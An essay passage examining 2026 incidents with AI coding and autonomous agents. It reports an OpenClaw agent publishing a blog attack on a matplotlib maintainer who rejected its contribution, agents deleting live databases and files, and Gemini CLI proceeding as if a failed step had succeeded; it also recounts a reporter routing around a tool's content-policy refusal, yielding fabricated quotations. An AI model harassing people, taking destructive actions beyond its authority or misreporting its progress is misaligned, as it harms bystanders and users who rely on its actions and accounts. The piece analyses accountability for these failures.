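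Suppose a user tells an agent never to delete a database table without permission, and the agent replies "I promise". A person's promise has some value because that person will remember it and face consequences for breaking it. The agent's promise is only text in the transcript, like Lemkin's code freeze. A new session may start without that transcript, and there are no consequences for the model if it deletes the table.

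In January 2026, Edwards published an essay about some fifty projects he had built with coding agents. He wrote that he had not had so much fun with a computer since learning BASIC at age nine, though, judging by the essay's title, he also burned himself out. Independent sources report little else from the essay and do not show how closely he supervised the agents.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

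One objection to Edwards' view is that software can pursue a goal and hurt somebody without being a person. In February 2026 an AI agent apparently did this to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts.

A GitHub account called MJ Rathbun had offered matplotlib a small speed improvement. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and because he had reserved the task for beginners who wanted practice. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that describing the task took him longer than making the change would have. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. It linked to the post in the project's discussion with the words "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026).

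Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. That fits Edwards' description, since a person who meant the apology would probably have taken the post down.

### How far a human directed the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, inside an isolated virtual machine that protected the operator's personal data. The virtual machine did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish to the open internet.

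The operator said most instructions were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not".

The operator also released SOUL.md, the file that defines the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to edit the file, so the agent may have written some of these lines itself. A promise saved in such a file would carry over to the next session, but the agent could delete it.

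Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Some of the evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted with minimal human involvement | 75% | It researched and published long posts faster than a person could, during 59 hours of continuous activity |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout and waited six days to come forward |
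| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen this kind of attack before, and people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

The 59 hours show that software was running, but they are weaker evidence of autonomy than they seem. Shambaugh places the attack eight hours into that stretch, and a single earlier message could have prompted it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, which appeared before the operator came forward, concluded that there was no way to know. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that a user could easily prompt it to.

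Shambaugh argues that whether someone ordered the attack matters less than people think. If someone did, harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. If nobody did, software acted on its own to attack a person who was in its way. A reader of his blog disagreed, arguing that people can pass off deliberate abuse as a machine's mistake. Shambaugh is right about the danger to future targets, but the reader has a point about blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent.

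The incident counts against "intelligence without agency" only if the phrase means that a model will not start anything harmful by itself, and supports it if the phrase means that nobody inside the model can be held responsible. On that second reading, responsibility falls on people, starting with the operator who had told the agent not to ask. The agent posted a comment arguing that its operator was less responsible because the guidance to stop arguing came only after the attack, though on Edwards' view there was nobody inside the model making that argument.

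But holding people responsible requires knowing who they are. The operator remained anonymous, and no single company could see everything the agent did because the operator had switched between several companies' models. Shambaugh therefore called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable.

### The false quotations

On Friday, 13 February, Ars Technica published an article by Edwards and his colleague Kyle Orland about the attack. Ars had not contacted Shambaugh, and the article attributed its quotations from him to his blog, where he had never written them. 404 Media reproduced one in which he supposedly warned that the line between human intent and machine output "will grow harder to trace".

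Edwards explained the error in a statement on the social network Bluesky two days later. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) and Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, quote enough of it to reconstruct the sequence:

1. Edwards was working from bed with a fever. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's post for an outline.
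2. The tool did not work. The post described harassment, which conflicted with the tool's content policy.
3. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. During that exchange he ended up with paraphrases of Shambaugh's words instead of the words themselves.
5. He did not check them against the blog post, and they went into the article as quotations.

Accounts differ on why the first tool failed. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026) reported that code on Shambaugh's site had blocked it. Before Edwards explained himself, Shambaugh had similarly guessed that a chatbot had failed to read his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and had invented something plausible.

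Edwards' version is first-hand, and the difference affects how easily someone can spot the error. If a model cannot read a page, it has to invent the contents and may get the subject or the opinions wrong. When it has the text, it can produce sentences that match the author's subject and opinions but not the wording. Those sentences are harder to notice, especially for someone who has read the original and remembers roughly what it said.

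Edwards took full responsibility. He said that he and Orland had written the article's text themselves and that Orland had no role in the error.

### Retraction and dismissal

Edwards asked Ars to withdraw the article after he realised the mistake. 404 Media reported that Ars removed it the same Friday, while TheWrap put the removal two days later. A staff message that a reader copied to Shambaugh's blog supports the Friday date, since it said that Ars had pulled the story and would probably have nothing more to report until Monday.

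In a note published on Sunday, 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the false quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. He wrote that Ars allowed AI-generated material only when it was clearly labelled and used for demonstration, and that the article had broken this rule. He said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

Fisher wrote of "fabricated quotations", while Edwards wrote that he had "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version". These descriptions are compatible, because Fisher was describing what Ars had published and Edwards was describing how he came to write it. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are exact, so even an accurate paraphrase would have been a false quotation.

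On 27 February, Ars closed its readers' discussion with a statement that it had completed its review and taken "the appropriate internal steps". By the next day, Edwards' biography on the site was in the past tense. Harrison Dupré confirmed that Ars had dismissed him. Ars said it did not comment on personnel decisions, and Edwards told her he was unable to comment, so neither gave a public reason.

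Techdirt argued that using AI does not excuse a reporter from basic fact-checking, but also blamed publishers that demand constant output and push AI into newsrooms. That criticism of the industry may be fair, though Edwards gave a narrower explanation, saying he should have taken a sick day.

Shambaugh called the aftermath an example of accountability working, because a named reporter and publication had admitted the error and readers knew whom to criticise. He had no such recourse against the agent. He still asked Ars to restore the original text with a specific explanation, because some people had taken the retraction to mean that the attack itself was in doubt.

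### The missing check

According to the archived report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini CLI lost data because it lacked a read-after-write check. Edwards similarly did not check the quotations against the blog post. Either check would have taken seconds. Searching the post for each quoted sentence would have exposed the problem.

Software could do this too. An extraction tool could discard any passage the model produces that does not match the source character for character. This would catch paraphrases, but not genuine sentences quoted out of context.

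Both errors also began with a failed step. Gemini CLI could not create the folder and carried on as if it had. Edwards' extraction tool refused the task, so he turned to ChatGPT to find out why, and text from that conversation ended up being used in place of the missing extracts. It makes sense to slow down after a step fails, because whatever replaces it has usually been tested less.

Gemini CLI ran the commands that apparently destroyed the files, but ChatGPT only produced text, which a person then put into the article. Edwards' error therefore didn't come from too much autonomy, and limits on what ChatGPT could do without permission would not have prevented it.

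Edwards was also better placed to check, because he had the source, while Gemini CLI may have been unable to look outside its project folder. He had been explaining confabulation to readers for almost three years and still skipped the check, an irony he acknowledged in his statement. Knowing about the problem did not prevent the error, which is a reason to build such checks into the software.

### Accidents and progress since

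Edwards' caution about what agents say has held up well. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) reported in March that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data.

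Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it both make and execute the changes had removed safety checks. Claude Code can be set to require the user's permission for chosen actions, but some programmers prefer to give the agent more freedom to save time.

AI's role in Amazon's own outages is more disputed. Nolan reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference had disappeared by the time Amazon met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said only one incident involved AI, and that the cause was a user error which its systems had allowed to spread too far. It also blamed "user error" for a December outage that, according to the Financial Times, followed changes by Amazon's Kiro coding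 agent.

The Amazon case shows a gap in Edwards' view. If a model cannot be responsible, some person or company must be, but that does not settle how to divide the blame between the engineer who let the agent act and the company that built a system in which one mistake could spread. Calling the failure "user error" puts most of the blame on the engineer.

These cases do not show how often agents cause accidents, because nobody has counted the jobs that went well. Agents also do a lot of useful work. Anthropic told Fortune that AI generated 70 to 90 percent of its code, and Spotify's co-chief executive said its best developers had not written a line of code since December. Advice to use agents only for weekend experiments would now be out of date.

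Checking their work still takes time. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30 percent of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. The difference may mean that juniors miss more of the faults. Better models should produce fewer faults, but the benefit shrinks if people also check less. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

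Edwards still builds with agents. In November 2026, in his only post on Vintage Computing and Gaming since he left Ars, he described a project he had begun in January and recently revived. *Apple II Agent* (Edwards, 2026) explains how a user can type a request on a 1980s Apple IIe and have Claude write the program. A Mac connects the old computer to the model and tests the program in emulators, software imitations of the Apple II. The agent loads the program into the real machine's memory only after this testing.

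He has made solitaire games and a *SimCity* clone this way. The post does not discuss how much autonomy agents should have, but the setup gives this agent plenty of freedom where mistakes do little harm. Most faults should show up in the emulator, and if a bad program gets through, switching off the Apple IIe clears it from memory.
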